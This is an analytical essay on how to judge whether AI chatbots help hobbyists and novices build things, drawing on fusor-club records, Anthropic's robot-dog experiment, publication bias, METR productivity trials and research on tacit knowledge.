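If AI makes fusors much easier to build, more people should be joining the Neutron Club. Hull's list has admission dates from 2014 onwards, so new entries can be counted by year. In the figures below, a team counts as one entry and promotions within the club are left out. One undated entry goes under 2022 because of its position in the list.

| Year | New Neutron Club entries |
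|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 |
| 2015 | 6 |
| 2016 | 3 |
| 2017 | 7 |
| 2018 | 3 |
| 2019 | 6 |
| 2020 | 2 |
| 2021 | 3 |
| 2022 | 4 |
| 2023 | 6 |

The list averages 4.3 new entries a year. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and the six entries in the following year are within the usual range. That isn't much evidence against an effect from AI, since the chatbots of 2023 were far weaker than those of 2026 and a fusor can take years to build. The early 2024 version of the list can't show whether the yearly number changed after 2023, the period that matters most.

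An up-to-date list would be useful, but one more year of data would probably not show whether the rate had changed. A single year would need at least nine new entries to stand out, since a count that high has only about a 3% chance of occurring if the underlying rate is still 4.3 a year. Even if AI had doubled the rate, the chance of seeing nine or more would be only about even. With three full years of data, a doubling would have about a 90% chance of standing out, assuming the earlier average is exact.

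A clear rise would still not show that AI caused it, because several other things changed over the same years.

Publicity seems to strongly influence whether people try to build a fusor. Reading online about Taylor Wilson, who built one at 14, inspired both Edwards and Oswalt. Mencarini told Red Hot Cyber that he first came across the idea in a YouTube video. Nazoordeen's threads on X reached a large audience and could easily have persuaded others to try, including some who then built a fusor without a chatbot.

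Help for builders also improved. Hull has written nearly all of the forum's guides to common questions, and each posted solution helps the next builder. Parts may have become cheaper or easier to find, although the reported costs vary too much to show a trend. Location also matters. Cristiano Machado, who built a fusor with his son in Brazil and joined the list in 2019, had to import almost everything and pay a 100% tax on it.

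Edwards's case suggests that an entry can appear on the list more than a year after the first claim. People who learn from a chatbot may also never apply to be listed. If they post on X instead of joining the forum, the yearly number of new entries could fall while the number of working fusors goes up.

Even if AI did cause a rise, it may have done so by leading more people to try. If 100 people a year attempt a fusor and 4% succeed, there are four new fusioneers a year. If AI publicity doubles the attempts and the success rate stays the same, there are eight. Someone who would never have started without a chatbot has arguably had some uplift from it, but only in the form of encouragement, which a film about fusors might also have provided. To distinguish more attempts from a higher success rate, the forum would need to record people when they start.

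To account for the growth in videos and online parts sales, researchers could compare fusor building with a second hobby that has had the same growth but for which chatbots are little use. Suppose the number of successful builders in that hobby rises by 50% while the number of new fusors doubles from four to eight a year. Researchers would then expect about six new fusors a year without AI, so the increase left to attribute to AI is a factor of about 1.3, not 2. Such a hobby would be difficult to find, because people now ask chatbots about nearly everything.

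### When several helpers share the credit

A builder who got help from a forum, friends, experts and a chatbot may not know which of them made the project succeed. Each contribution may have been necessary, may have only saved time, or may have been easy to replace.

Before chatbots, other people supplied much of the same help. Wilson, in Popular Science's *How To Build A Home Fusion Reactor*, says that forum members were generous with advice and that there were few other sources of know-how on vacuum problems. Machado writes that people on the forum "helped us on every problem we had". Any one member's help must often have been replaceable, since another member could have answered, but many builders may have needed the forum as a whole.

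Claude's contribution to Nazoordeen's fusors is harder to classify because Core Memory and his own thread describe the advice mainly in general terms. Claude probably saved him time when it found answers in the documents he had given it, since he could have searched them himself. Its help may have been necessary when it explained something he would not have understood on his own, unless one of his correspondents would have explained it.

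Aidan McMillan's mother told Gibson that with some of the texts he read for his fusor, "he had to Google every word". A chatbot could probably have taken him through those texts much faster, but he got through them anyway, and his fusor worked.

When a project has a deadline, saving time can decide whether it succeeds. Nazoordeen was in San Francisco only for the summer, and most of his housemates had already gone back to Canada when Ashlee Vance visited. If Claude saved him three weeks, he might have had to abandon the first fusor without it, even though every answer was available elsewhere. Rosie's vaccine might also have come too late if the design had arrived six months later. A log should therefore mention any deadline and how long the builder had been stuck before asking the AI.

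The shares of credit given to different sources of help also need not add up to 100%. Suppose a beginner has a 5% chance of finishing a project with neither a forum nor a chatbot, 50% with only the forum, 10% with only the chatbot, and 60% with both. The chatbot adds 10 percentage points if the beginner already has the forum, and the forum adds 50 if the beginner already has the chatbot. Those gains total 60 points, although the two together raise the chance by only 55, because the 5-point benefit of combining them is counted in both gains. Since the beginner would have had the forum anyway, the uplift from the chatbot is 10 points. The beginner might still honestly report that the chatbot was essential, because they talked to it every evening.

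If a friend and a chatbot would each have stopped a builder from touching a live wire, the builder needed at least one of them, but neither was necessary by itself.

Claims to have worked alone need the same care, and people made them before chatbots too. Chaudhry, who had just turned 14 when he applied to the Neutron Club in 2016, wrote that he had built his fusor "completely on my own". He then mentioned his parents' money and parts from his father, who owned a medical equipment company. He presumably meant that he did the building himself, which may well be true. A builder who writes that "AI did it" may be leaving out just as much other help.

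To judge whether a project would have succeeded without AI, a reader can take the two or three problems that nearly stopped it and search for answers that were available at the time. If a forum already had a clear answer, the builder probably could have solved the problem without the chatbot. If the builder had asked the forum first and got no useful answer for a month, the evidence that the chatbot made a difference is much stronger. This check would take an informed reader a few hours per log and would work only if the builder had kept dated records.

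### Two teams with robot dogs

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports a small experiment from August 2025 that directly compared work with and without AI, the comparison missing from project logs, on hardware that a hobbyist might buy. The company randomly assigned eight of its researchers and engineers, none with much experience of robots, to two teams of four, one with Claude and one without. Each team had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball.

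The work had three phases. First, the teams steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller, which was meant only to familiarize them with the robot. Next, they had to connect their own computers to it, get data from its camera and its lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of the day's eight tasks and the other team completed six. Neither team got the robot to retrieve the ball on its own.

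The difference in speed was larger. *Project Fetch*, a follow-up by Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), reports that the team with Claude took 181 minutes on the four programming tasks that both teams completed, while the other team took 361. Claude roughly halved the time, but the team without it also finished these tasks. In the follow-up, a newer model did them alone in under ten minutes.

Claude's most striking advantage was in connecting to the robot. The internet has many descriptions of how to do this, some of them wrong, and the team without Claude believed a wrong one and gave up on the easiest method too early. They had still not connected by lunch, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint.

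Without the hint, the team might have taken much longer than 361 minutes or never connected at all, so the measured gap probably understates how far behind they were. The hint also shows that one tip from a knowledgeable person could replace much of what Claude had contributed at that point. A hobbyist on a good forum might have got the same tip within a day.

Claude didn't help with everything. Once the team without Claude had a video feed, it was faster at writing its steering program, and it was also faster at working out how to track the robot's position. Its steering program was clumsier to use, though, because it relied on occasional still pictures instead of live video. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code and spent some of the day on side projects, including a controller that took commands in ordinary English. A log of that team's day would probably have looked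 impressive, and readers would have found it difficult to tell the side projects from progress towards the goal.

The experiment is weak evidence about hobbyists because it compared only two teams, and people within a team worked together, so it is closer to two observations than to eight. If Claude had made no difference, the team with Claude would still have had a 50% chance of being faster. The gap was large, but with one team on each side, there is no way to tell how much two such teams would differ without Claude. One person who happened to know about network connections might have saved a team several hours.

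The participants were also Anthropic employees who used Claude every day, and those on the team without it said it felt strange to lose it. Anthropic accepts that people less familiar with AI would probably show a smaller difference. The company was testing its own product, and the participants knew which team had it.

Most of the measured work was programming. The robots arrived assembled, and nobody had to buy parts, solder a joint or find a leak. The result fits the larger effects that trials have found for computer work, but it is weak evidence about the hands-on parts of a project. It is perhaps most relevant to a hobbyist who has bought a working device and can't connect it to a laptop, a common reason electronics projects stall.

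### Projects that allow a usable comparison

Short projects on standard equipment are the easiest to compare. Robot kits, home sensors and small circuit boards cost little enough for researchers to give many teams the same task and time them. Project Fetch took a single day, and the main improvement would be to repeat it with 20 or 30 teams of hobbyists, so that researchers could see how much teams without AI differ from one another. They could also write down in advance when a stuck team would get a hint, and count the hints as part of the result.

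Longer projects need a historical record. Fusors have one of the better ones, because the test of success is clear and experienced members check each claim. But the record omits failures, so it is impossible to know what a committed beginner's chances were, and a few entries a year can reveal only a large change. Hobbies with more participants and a fixed test would provide better evidence. Amateur radio might be a candidate, if clubs recorded who started a first transmitter as well as who finished one. School competitions could also work, since they usually register teams at the start, although changing the task each year would spoil the comparison.

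The home genome is an intermediate case. Buyers of the same sequencer follow the same kit instructions, so a manufacturer that knew how many got a usable result with and without a chatbot could begin to estimate how much the chatbot helped. But buyers who use a chatbot may differ from those who don't, and some may use one only because their first run failed.

There seems to be no comparable record of pet owners who tried to design a vaccine like Rosie's before AI. Professionals had made personalised cancer vaccines, but their success is weak evidence of what Conyngham would have managed with a search engine and the same two research centres. The best substitute for such a record would be to ask specialists, before telling them what the chatbot had advised, which of his decisions a capable data analyst could have made from published papers. Their answers would be opinions, and the virologists'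 forecasts for the 153-person trial show how far off such opinions can be.

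## Which projects get published, and how far one report should move an estimate

Someone has to attempt a project, finish it and write it up before anyone can read the log. An editor or journalist usually has to notice the log before it reaches a wide audience. Projects drop out at every stage, so those that remain aren't a fair sample of what people started. How far a log should change an estimate of AI uplift therefore depends partly on projects nobody hears about.

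### How few projects become public

Most people who invent something useful at home make no effort to show it to others. In 2012 and 2013, de Jong, von Hippel and colleagues surveyed 2,048 people in Finland about what they had created in their spare time (*Market failure in the diffusion of consumer-developed innovations*, 2015). From a random sample of 993 respondents, they estimate that 5.4% of people aged 18 to 65 had made or modified a product for their own use in the previous three years.

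Of the 624 people who reported making something, the team kept only 176, mainly by excluding things people could have bought, things they had made for a job, and things that did nothing new. A radio built from a kit would not count, so ordinary hobby projects must be much more common than the projects counted here.

The inventors thought that 61% of the 176 inventions would be useful to other people, but they had shown only 18% to other individuals and 6% to a business. Secrecy was rarely the reason, since about 84% of the inventors were willing to share what they knew freely with at least some people. De Jong and colleagues suggest that explaining an invention takes effort from the inventor but mostly benefits strangers. *First adoption of consumer innovations* (de Jong, Gillert and Stock, 2018) found similar behaviour among 164 German inventors. Whether anyone else adopted an invention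 was unrelated to how useful it was, unless the inventor was keen to sell it.

Researchers have run similar surveys in other countries, starting with the 1,173 British adults in *Comparing Business and Household Sector Innovation in Consumer Products*.

| Country | People who made or modified a product in the past three years | Share of inventions that other people or companies took up |
|---|---|---|
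| Finland | 5.4% | 19.0% |
| United Kingdom | 6.1% | 17.1% |
| United States | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Japan | 3.7% | 5.0% |

These surveys predate chatbots. The last column is only a rough guide to how many builders post a log, because a neighbour may copy a design that never appears online, and a posted design may never be copied. Each national figure also comes from only about 80 to 180 inventions. Still, the differences between countries are a reason not to assume that builders always share the same proportion of what they make.

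Surveys of online maker communities can't fill the gap, because they reach only people who have already joined a place where makers share projects. In *DIY Projects, Communities and Cultures*, for example, Kuznetsov and Paulos surveyed more than 2,600 members of six such communities.

In Finland, inventors who had worked with relatives or friends were about 14 percentage points more likely to show their inventions to other individuals, and the few who had worked with a business were 44 points more likely. If the same is true of AI-assisted projects, published logs will overrepresent builders who had human help. Perceived usefulness made less difference. Inventors had shown 23% of the inventions they thought valuable to many people and 12% of those they thought valuable to nobody else, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

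The Finnish results also provide little evidence about failure, because the team asked people what they had created, not what they had attempted. About 85% of the inventors said their invention met their needs very well or perfectly. There seems to be no comparable figure for how many hobbyists abandon a project and never post about it.

Makers probably have ordinary reasons for not posting their failures. An abandoned project usually has no clear end that would prompt a write-up, since its owner may intend for years to return to it. Describing a failure takes as long as describing a success and earns less admiration, and someone who followed a chatbot's bad advice may prefer not to mention it. Even successful builders have a reason to leave out dead ends, since readers who want to copy the project need only the steps that worked.

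Editors and journalists then choose among the projects that people post. Hackaday's editors look for something special, so a competent but routine build is unlikely to appear there whether or not AI made it possible. One commenter complained about well-made video projects that exist mainly to attract views. The audience for such videos favours machines that look good on camera, such as a chamber full of glowing plasma.

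Using AI can make a project more or less likely to be published. Several Hackaday readers wrote that they had no interest in projects where AI did all the work, and a builder who expects this reaction may leave the chatbot out of the log. The general press seems to prefer projects that involve AI. Many hobbyists have made a fusor glow, and Nazoordeen's would probably have had much less coverage if Claude had not been involved. Specialist sites may therefore understate how many projects used AI, and newspaper coverage may make those projects look more unusual than they are.

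### Six times as many logs, but the same success rate

The number of logs is the number of attempts, multiplied by the success rate, multiplied by the share of successful builders who post. AI could therefore increase the number of logs by attracting more people to a hobby and making projects easier to write up, without improving anyone's chance of success. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

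| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 400 |
| Success rate | 10% | 10% |
| Finished projects | 10 | 40 |
| Share of finished projects that builders post | One half | Three quarters |
| Logs | 5 | 30 |

If attempts rise from 100 to 400 and the share of finished projects that people post rises from 50% to 75%, the number of logs rises sixfold, from 5 to 30, even though a beginner's chance of finishing a project stays at 10%. Someone who saw only the logs could not distinguish this from a hobby in which 100 people still try, half of those who finish still post, and the success rate rises from 10% to 60%.

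Both changes in the table are plausible. A chatbot can make a difficult project look approachable, and it can turn rough notes into a presentable post in a few minutes.

The extra attempts still matter for estimating how many people will complete a certain kind of project, because there are now 30 more working machines.

Newcomers can also hide a real benefit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI raises the success rate of the 100 original enthusiasts from 10% to 15%. It also attracts 300 casual newcomers, who would have had a 2% chance of success without AI and have a 5% chance with it. AI has helped both groups, but the overall success rate has fallen from 10% to 7.5% because most attempts now come from less committed people. So even if a forum recorded every attempt, readers would need some information about who made them to judge whether AI had helped.

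### What a single log can show

One log can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how likely it was to appear anyway. The likelihood ratio measures this strength by dividing the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true by the probability of seeing it if a rival hypothesis is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither.

In another invented example, 1,000 beginners attempt a project with AI, and one in ten of those who succeed posts a log. One hypothesis is that AI doesn't help and 5% succeed, the same as without it. The other is that AI raises the success rate to 7%.

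At a 5% success rate, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of leading to a log (0.05 × 0.1). The chance that none of the 1,000 attempts leads to a log is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so the chance of at least one log is 0.993. At a 7% success rate, that chance is 0.999. The likelihood ratio is 0.999 divided by 0.993, or about 1.006. A reader who first thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the chance that AI helps at 50.1%.

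One verified log is much stronger evidence if hardly anyone succeeds without AI. Suppose the success rate without it is 1 in 100,000. If AI adds nothing, the chance that 1,000 attempts lead to at least one log is about 0.001. If AI raises the success rate to 5%, the chance is 0.993, as before. One verified log therefore favours the 5% rate by about 1,000 to 1. A reader who started at 100 to 1 against the 5% rate would multiply their odds by this ratio and end at about 10 to 1 in favour.

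The next table covers cases between these extremes. It keeps the 1,000 attempts and the one in ten who post, and compares "AI adds nothing" with "AI raises the success rate to 5%".

| Success rate without AI | Chance of at least one log if AI adds nothing | How strongly one log favours the 5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.63 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.095 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 100 to 1 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.001 | 1,000 to 1 |

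People often made fusors glow before AI, so another glowing fusor is very weak evidence of AI uplift. Neutrons are harder to judge because nobody knows how often builders as committed as Nazoordeen achieved fusion without AI. Even a confirmed neutron reading from his second machine could be very weak evidence or quite strong evidence.

Several assumptions behind the 1,000-to-1 figure could easily be wrong, including the number of attempts. If a million people had tried instead of 1,000, a success rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about ten successes and, on average, one log. The chance of at least one log would be 63%, and the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.6. Someone who finds an impressive project online is often seeing the best result from a very large group, and rarely knows the group's size.

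The calculation also treats all beginners alike. Suppose one of the 1,000 is exceptionally able and well connected, and has an even chance of success with or without AI. That person alone lowers the ratio from about 1,000 to about 20. Carlos Paz-Soldan's remark that the average student could not have built Nazoordeen's first fusor suggests that Nazoordeen may have been such a person.

False logs limit the ratio further. If a false log has a 1% chance of appearing and surviving people's checks, the ratio falls from about 1,000 to about 90, and it could never exceed 100 however rare real success was. Better checks are therefore most valuable for the most surprising projects. They add little for a garden weather station, where the ratio is close to 1 even if the log is certainly true.

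Counting logs provides only weak evidence in the comparison between 5% and 7% success rates. On average, five logs would appear at the lower rate and seven at the higher one. Seeing exactly seven would favour the higher rate by only about 1.4 to 1. A 5% success rate would also produce seven logs on average if successful builders had started posting 14% of the time instead of 10%.

### Whether builders can judge how much AI helped

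A log is evidence that a project succeeded, but most builders also say how much they think the AI contributed. A reader might hope that this opinion makes up for the missing comparison, since the builder presumably has a better idea than anyone else of what would have happened without AI.

Experienced programmers were poor judges of this in METR's first trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The tasks took about two hours on average, and nearly all were randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI use.

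The developers predicted that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. At those rates, a developer would believe that a job that takes an hour without AI had taken 48 minutes with it, when it had taken about 71. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

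The developers misjudged AI's overall effect, but the measured times that revealed the mistake came from their own records for each task. They were much better at recording how long a task took than at estimating how long it would have taken another way. Similarly, a hobbyist's dated record of hours is more useful than a remark at the end of a project that AI saved a month.

A participant in the trial later wrote, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, that they had not submitted some tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. AI may have been more useful for those tasks, so the 19% slowdown may not describe the developers' work as a whole. But this doesn't explain the gap between prediction and measurement, since both covered the same tasks.

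These were experts using the tools of early 2025 on code they already understood. A novice with a current model could benefit far more. METR thinks developers were probably getting more of a speedup by early 2026, but its second trial could not measure how much more because it missed many of the most enthusiastic AI users.

The second trial had other problems that also apply to hobbyists. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Some said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they could use AI. A hobbyist who leaves an agent to write code overnight has the same difficulty measuring time, so "it took me two hours" could mean two hours of attention or two hours from start to finish.

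People also disagree about what counts as a benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected a difference because AI encourages people to take on jobs that are now quick but weren't worth doing before. For example, a hobbyist might use AI to build an elaborate phone app for a weather station in one evening instead of three weeks, but without AI they might have been content to read the temperature off a small screen.

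Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater gain in value. METR could look at public work from two of them, and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. That knowledge could make them better judges, or they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR e-mailed replied, so the survey has its own selection bias.

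The general public makes a similar error. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 2,691 participants, of simple tasks such as adding two numbers or editing text. On average, people expected a chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. On the easiest versions, using the chatbot took ten seconds longer than working alone, partly because people had to write a prompt.

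Participants predicted their time without AI quite well (99 seconds, compared with an actual 94). Nearly all the error was in their estimate of the time with AI (about 43 seconds, compared with an actual 86). This result doesn't transfer directly to a builder's first fusor or circuit board. Everyone has some idea of how long it takes to edit a paragraph, but someone who has never built a fusor has no experience from which to judge how the project would have gone without AI. First-time builders may therefore misjudge both how long the work took with AI and how long it would have taken without it.

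One possible cause of the error is that people confuse effort with time. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, found that tasks felt easier with AI, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, but overall took just as long. On one logic problem, people expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but it made them nearly two minutes slower, mostly because the chatbot's answers were long and hard to follow. A builder who writes that AI made a project much easier may be right about how it felt. That is a real benefit, and could keep someone going through a dull month of fault-finding, but the builder's report doesn't show that the project was quicker or that it would have failed without AI.

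Experience with AI doesn't reliably correct the error. In the third study in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone. Those who had used AI then chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that these later tasks would be quicker without AI.

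Over a longer period, opinions in the 153-person biology trial moved the other way. Hong and colleagues asked participants in weeks 2 and 8 whether AI was helping them or, for the internet-only group, whether it would have helped. Belief that AI was useful fell among participants with access to it and rose in the internet-only group. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI users' disappointment probably wasn't just a reaction to difficult work.

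The two findings are compatible if people need clear feedback to judge AI well. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct a sentence rarely finds out how long the alternative would have taken. In the laboratory, failed experiments gave participants repeated reasons to doubt the advice. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group made its first requests for DNA-assembly materials sooner but asked for the right materials about as often as the other group. In week 2, a participant could reasonably have taken the early start for progress.

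Makers are therefore likely to give the AI more credit in a post from the first exciting weekend than in one from two months later, and someone whose opinion of the chatbot fell because the project failed may never post. The internet-only group's growing optimism is also a problem, because people who have never tried a project with AI may be especially ready to believe a log that praises it.

A likelihood ratio can also show how much weight to give the statement "I could never have done this without AI". Suppose one in five AI-assisted successes depended on AI, as the cell-culture results in the biology trial would imply. Suppose also that 90% of the builders who needed AI and 60% of those who didn't make this statement (both figures are invented). The ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, so the statement raises the probability that a builder needed AI from 20% to about 27%.

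Better records could raise the probability much further. For example, a dated forum thread might show that the builder was stuck on a fault for a month, tried everyone's suggestions, and fixed it the day after asking a chatbot. If 30% of the builders who needed AI had a record like that, but only 3% of the others did, the likelihood ratio would be 10 and the probability would rise from 20% to about 71%.

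## Whether hands-on skill passed from the AI to the builder

A builder who needed AI to finish a project may still be unable to repeat it without AI. With the garden weather station that kept restarting, the chatbot might have supplied a fact, such as how much power a radio draws, diagnosed the fault, or written the station's code. Or it might have taught the builder to recognise a weak power supply in the next project without a chatbot. The builder gained a skill only in the last case, but a photograph of the working station would look the same in all four.

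AI can give a builder uplift without teaching them any skill. A beginner who finishes a radio with AI and would have failed without it has had uplift, even if they forget everything within a week. But skill helps with what the builder does next, because they can notice wrong advice and keep working when the model is unavailable or can't solve the problem. If a builder writes that AI "taught me electronics", a working radio isn't enough evidence for that claim.

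### Working code and lower test scores

Students who used ChatGPT for a small electronics task did it about as well as students who worked without it, but knew less afterwards. In *Using ChatGPT with Novice Arduino Programmers* (2024), Johnson, Doss and Estepp had 33 undergraduates program an Arduino, a cheap circuit board popular with hobbyists, to make two small lights blink in a particular order. Seventeen wrote their own programs and 16 used ChatGPT 3.5.

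The two groups' programs received similar scores. But on a test of Arduino programming afterwards, the students who had written their own programs scored 0.76 standard deviations higher. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a random student who worked without ChatGPT would outscore a random ChatGPT user about 70% of the time. The students who worked without ChatGPT were also more confident in their programming, by a similar margin.

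The experiment was small, and the students took the test only at the end, so differences in what they already knew could explain some of the gap. It also used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old. A current model would write better code, but students might learn even less from it, because they have little reason to read a program that works the first time.

In a follow-up that Science Societies describes, nine of 11 pairs of students got a working program from ChatGPT, using one to six prompts. University of Arkansas' *Study Shows Successful Use of ChatGPT in Ag Education* quotes Johnson's conclusion that agriculture students can solve moderately difficult problems with ChatGPT "without any deep knowledge of programming". Anyone who posted the blinking lights online could truthfully say they had made them with AI. But students in the first experiment did about as well without ChatGPT, so even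 the uplift in performance may have been small on this task.

Tian and Boback (2026), in *AI-assisted Arduino Coding in First-Year Engineering Team Projects*, studied work more like a hobbyist's. Teams of four or five students at the University of Virginia spent about five weeks building working prototypes with circuits, mechanical parts and code. Of the 59 students who answered the survey, 36 had used AI. Thirty of those 36 said they understood most or all of their code, and 29 said AI had made them more confident at debugging, but only seven said they could recreate the code without outside resources.

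Tian and Boback interpret this as a sign of dependency rather than skill transfer. That may be too harsh, because "outside resources" included ordinary documentation, which professional programmers consult all the time. Twenty-two of the AI users also said AI had let them write more complex code, so they may have been judging themselves against a harder program than they would have attempted alone. Since the seven are counted only among AI users, the figure can't show that AI caused the problem. Still, the gap between 30 and seven is a good reason not to treat "I understand how it all works" in a project log as evidence that the builder could do it again.

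### Know-how that people can't or don't put into words

Unlike code, much of what a builder does with their hands isn't made of words, which is why tacit knowledge comes up so often in arguments about AI and physical work. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi observed that he knew how to ride a bicycle and swim, but couldn't tell anyone how he kept his balance or stayed afloat.

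Polanyi thought that people concentrating on a task rely on many details they aren't attending to, and that they may be unsure of those details or not know them at all. Someone soldering a joint watches the metal melt and relies on the feel of the iron without noticing it. If asked later how they did it, they would probably describe the metal. A hobbyist can therefore write an honest log that leaves out the most important part of the technique.

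The sociologist Harry Collins studied what happens when people try to learn hands-on skills from documents. In 1970 a Canadian laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. The following summer Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The laser suited his study because its beam could make a laboratory wall smoke, so nobody could argue about whether it worked.

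Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he had spoken to had managed to build a TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people changing jobs. The first attempt after a visit often failed. One British group built what they believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up.

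One obstacle was the length of a wire. As Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put a large, heavy component on the bench, which made the wire to the laser too long for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laser built a frame to hold the component up close. At first nobody understood that the wire mattered, so nobody mentioned it.

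The experts also passed on unnecessary requirements. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. But a third laboratory had shaped its electrodes roughly with a file, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both kinds worked well. A chatbot trained on experts' writing might repeat this sort of mistake, and a beginner would have no reason to doubt it.

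Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* describes the first, relational knowledge, as tacit "for no deep reason". An expert may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the learner needs to hear. Somatic knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a group. For example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf can vary and still be good enough takes someone who knows what the group accepts.

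Collins believes that people could in principle put relational and somatic knowledge into words, but that nobody will be able to do so for collective knowledge in the foreseeable future. Even for somatic knowledge, a description isn't enough to pass on the skill, since a beginner who read a complete description of balancing still couldn't ride a bicycle down the street.

The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the learner, so it is easy to overestimate how much of a skill is physical. Collins now thinks that much of the knowledge the laser builders lacked was relational. The length of the wire seems a clear example, because once somebody knew that it mattered, one sentence would have been enough to explain it.

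| Kind of know-how | Example from a hobby | What could carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated (relational) | A wire has to be short | A sentence or a photograph, once someone knows it matters |
| In the body (somatic) | Keeping a soldering iron steady | Video can show the movement, but the learner has to practise |
| Held by a group (collective) | What Fusor.net members accept as proof of neutrons | Written rules carry some of it; the rest comes from taking part |

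AI is probably most useful for relational tacit knowledge. For example, Nazoordeen's calls with other fusor builders were a good way to get experts to mention things they had never written down. He gave Claude the transcripts, so it could repeat those things whenever he needed them.

### What video can show and a chatbot can't

A harder test of whether words and pictures can convey skill comes from physicists who wanted to use sapphire in gravitational-wave detectors. For about 20 years, a team in Moscow had reported that its sapphire crystals kept vibrating for an extraordinarily long time once set ringing. No Western laboratory could reproduce this. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) followed a group in Glasgow that tried.

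In 1998 the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still could not make the measurement. He returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week of very long days they succeeded. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so the skill had clearly passed. Project logs almost never show the learner repeating the task in a different place and without the teacher.

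Collins says that some information has to be pointed out, demonstrated or felt in person, because words, diagrams and photographs can't convey it. A visitor can also pick up a habit from an expert without either of them realising that it matters. A chatbot can't describe a habit that nobody has noticed, but a video might show it by accident, and an attentive viewer could copy it.

This may partly explain why both groups in the 153-person trial rated YouTube above any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration works better than text for teaching people how to keep samples uncontaminated or what healthy cells look like. The ratings are opinions, and they don't show that videos made anyone succeed. AI models can also process images, so a beginner could send a photograph of a doubtful joint or a cloudy sample and ask what was wrong. The photograph gives the model information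 about the learner's work, but it doesn't show the learner how to move.

Professionals are even more doubtful about AI's place in hands-on work. For *Beyond the Desk* (2026), Hou, Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people who do physical work in laboratories or in the field, most of them at their workplaces. The interviewees said they didn't rely on AI for this work because the consequences of a mistake could be too serious, computers were often awkward to use in those settings, and they didn't think AI could match an experienced person's judgment and touch. Some of them make tiny fuel capsules for fusion research, and Hou and colleagues point out that training a model on video wouldn't capture how a capsule feels through a precision tool.

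Hou and colleagues asked interviewees to sketch an ideal assistant. The interviewees mostly drew systems that would work in the background, for example to track running tasks or organise the laboratory's knowledge. One wanted to keep doing "the actual work [myself]".

The interviews give the opinions of experts, who have the least to gain from a basic explanation. Hobbyists also work under different conditions, since they can keep a chatbot open all evening and learn from mistakes that ruin only a five-dollar circuit board. The interviews are therefore better evidence that AI can't yet replace an expert's hands-on skill than that it can't help a beginner develop that skill.

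### Where the novices in the trial went wrong

The trial's main result was no significant difference between the groups. An analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, shows that for one task it is at best half right to explain this by saying that the models could supply the biology but the novices lacked the manual skill. That explanation had made the result seem, to some people, to confirm the importance of tacit knowledge.

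In the DNA-assembly task, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer, and then carry out the lab work. According to the original scoring, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. The other 44 appeared to have made the right choice and then failed at the lab work.

But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks for each person's last attempt and found that only 33 had used the right materials. Four of those had used the wrong method, which left 29 people who could have succeeded.

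| What happened to the 77 people with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials in their last attempt | 27 |
| Used the right materials but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right materials and method but didn't succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

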